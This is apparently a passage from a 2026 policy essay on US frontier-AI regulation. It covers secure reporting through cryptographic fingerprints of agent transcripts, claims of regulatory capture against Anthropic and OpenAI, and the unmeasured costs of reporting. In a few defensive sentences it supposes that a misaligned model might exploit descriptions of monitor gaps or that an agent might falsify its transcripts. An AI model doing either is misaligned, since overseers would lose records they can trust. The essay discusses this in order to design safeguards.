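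The security objection to reporting requirements is more serious than the complaint about paperwork, because a description of what a company's monitors miss could help a thief, a rival or a misaligned model. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists information security, cost and damage to a company's reputation among the main risks of outside reviews, but argues that practices from other industries could partly reduce all three.

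Officials can leave transcripts with a company until they need to read them. The company could send the regulator only a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone edits the file. Someone who stole the fingerprints would learn almost nothing about the transcripts. If investigators asked for the transcripts a year later, they could recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with the originals.

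Fingerprinting transcripts would not help if the company deleted a file, or if an agent falsified a transcript before anyone took its fingerprint. The law would still need penalties for missing records, and the logging system would have to be out of the agents' reach. But for most purposes, fingerprinting seems better than copying millions of transcripts to a state office.

The states will still need to exchange some confidential reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. That would leave fewer systems to protect, but the shared platform would become more valuable to attackers.

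### Whether the big companies want rules that suit them

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry rather than the public. Sacks says Amodei's plan is a clear case. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the term is too mild, because the big companies would not need to capture rules they had created themselves.

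Supporters of regulation have similar suspicions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the plan has had a "chilly reception" outside the company.

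Amodei's sincerity is hard to judge from outside. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which is some evidence of sincerity because such a delay is expensive. But the company in the lead is also in the best position to wait. It is more useful to ask who would bear the burden of each rule.

Reporting duties that begin at $500 million in revenue apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals and mostly spare startups, so they would be a poor way to crush small competitors. The accusation that a rule is meant to do that is more plausible for a compute threshold with no revenue test, or for a percentage cap on research computing, which would favour companies with many customers.

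Large companies can also benefit from rules that are too weak. Anthropic's leaked bill and OpenAI's plan would both override state laws while giving federal officials little or no power to block a model. Both proposals would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from stricter rules without burdening startups much.

Noah (2026) sensibly concludes in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies should still comment on drafts, because they know which logs exist and what they cost to keep. Officials could then publish those comments and ask independent experts and smaller companies to check them.

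### What nobody has measured yet

California's law and the EU's duties on frontier developers have not visibly held back the leading companies. Anthropic's research was speeding up when METR studied it in the autumn, and investors valued the company at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November. Progress might have been slightly faster without these reporting requirements, but there is no obvious group for comparison because every leading US developer became subject to California's law at the same time.

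The benefits of reporting are as uncertain as the costs. Researchers don't know how many accidents it has prevented, whether any startup has limited its development to stay below a reporting threshold, or how many hours of safety research the reports have displaced. No developer appears to have published how much time its staff spend on the reports.

That last number would be easy to collect. Regulators could ask each company to add one line to its filings giving the hours that engineers, safety researchers and lawyers each spent preparing them. The best time to start would be before January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. The largest developers already report to California, so the increase in their hours in the following months would give a rough estimate of the extra work that overlapping state laws create.
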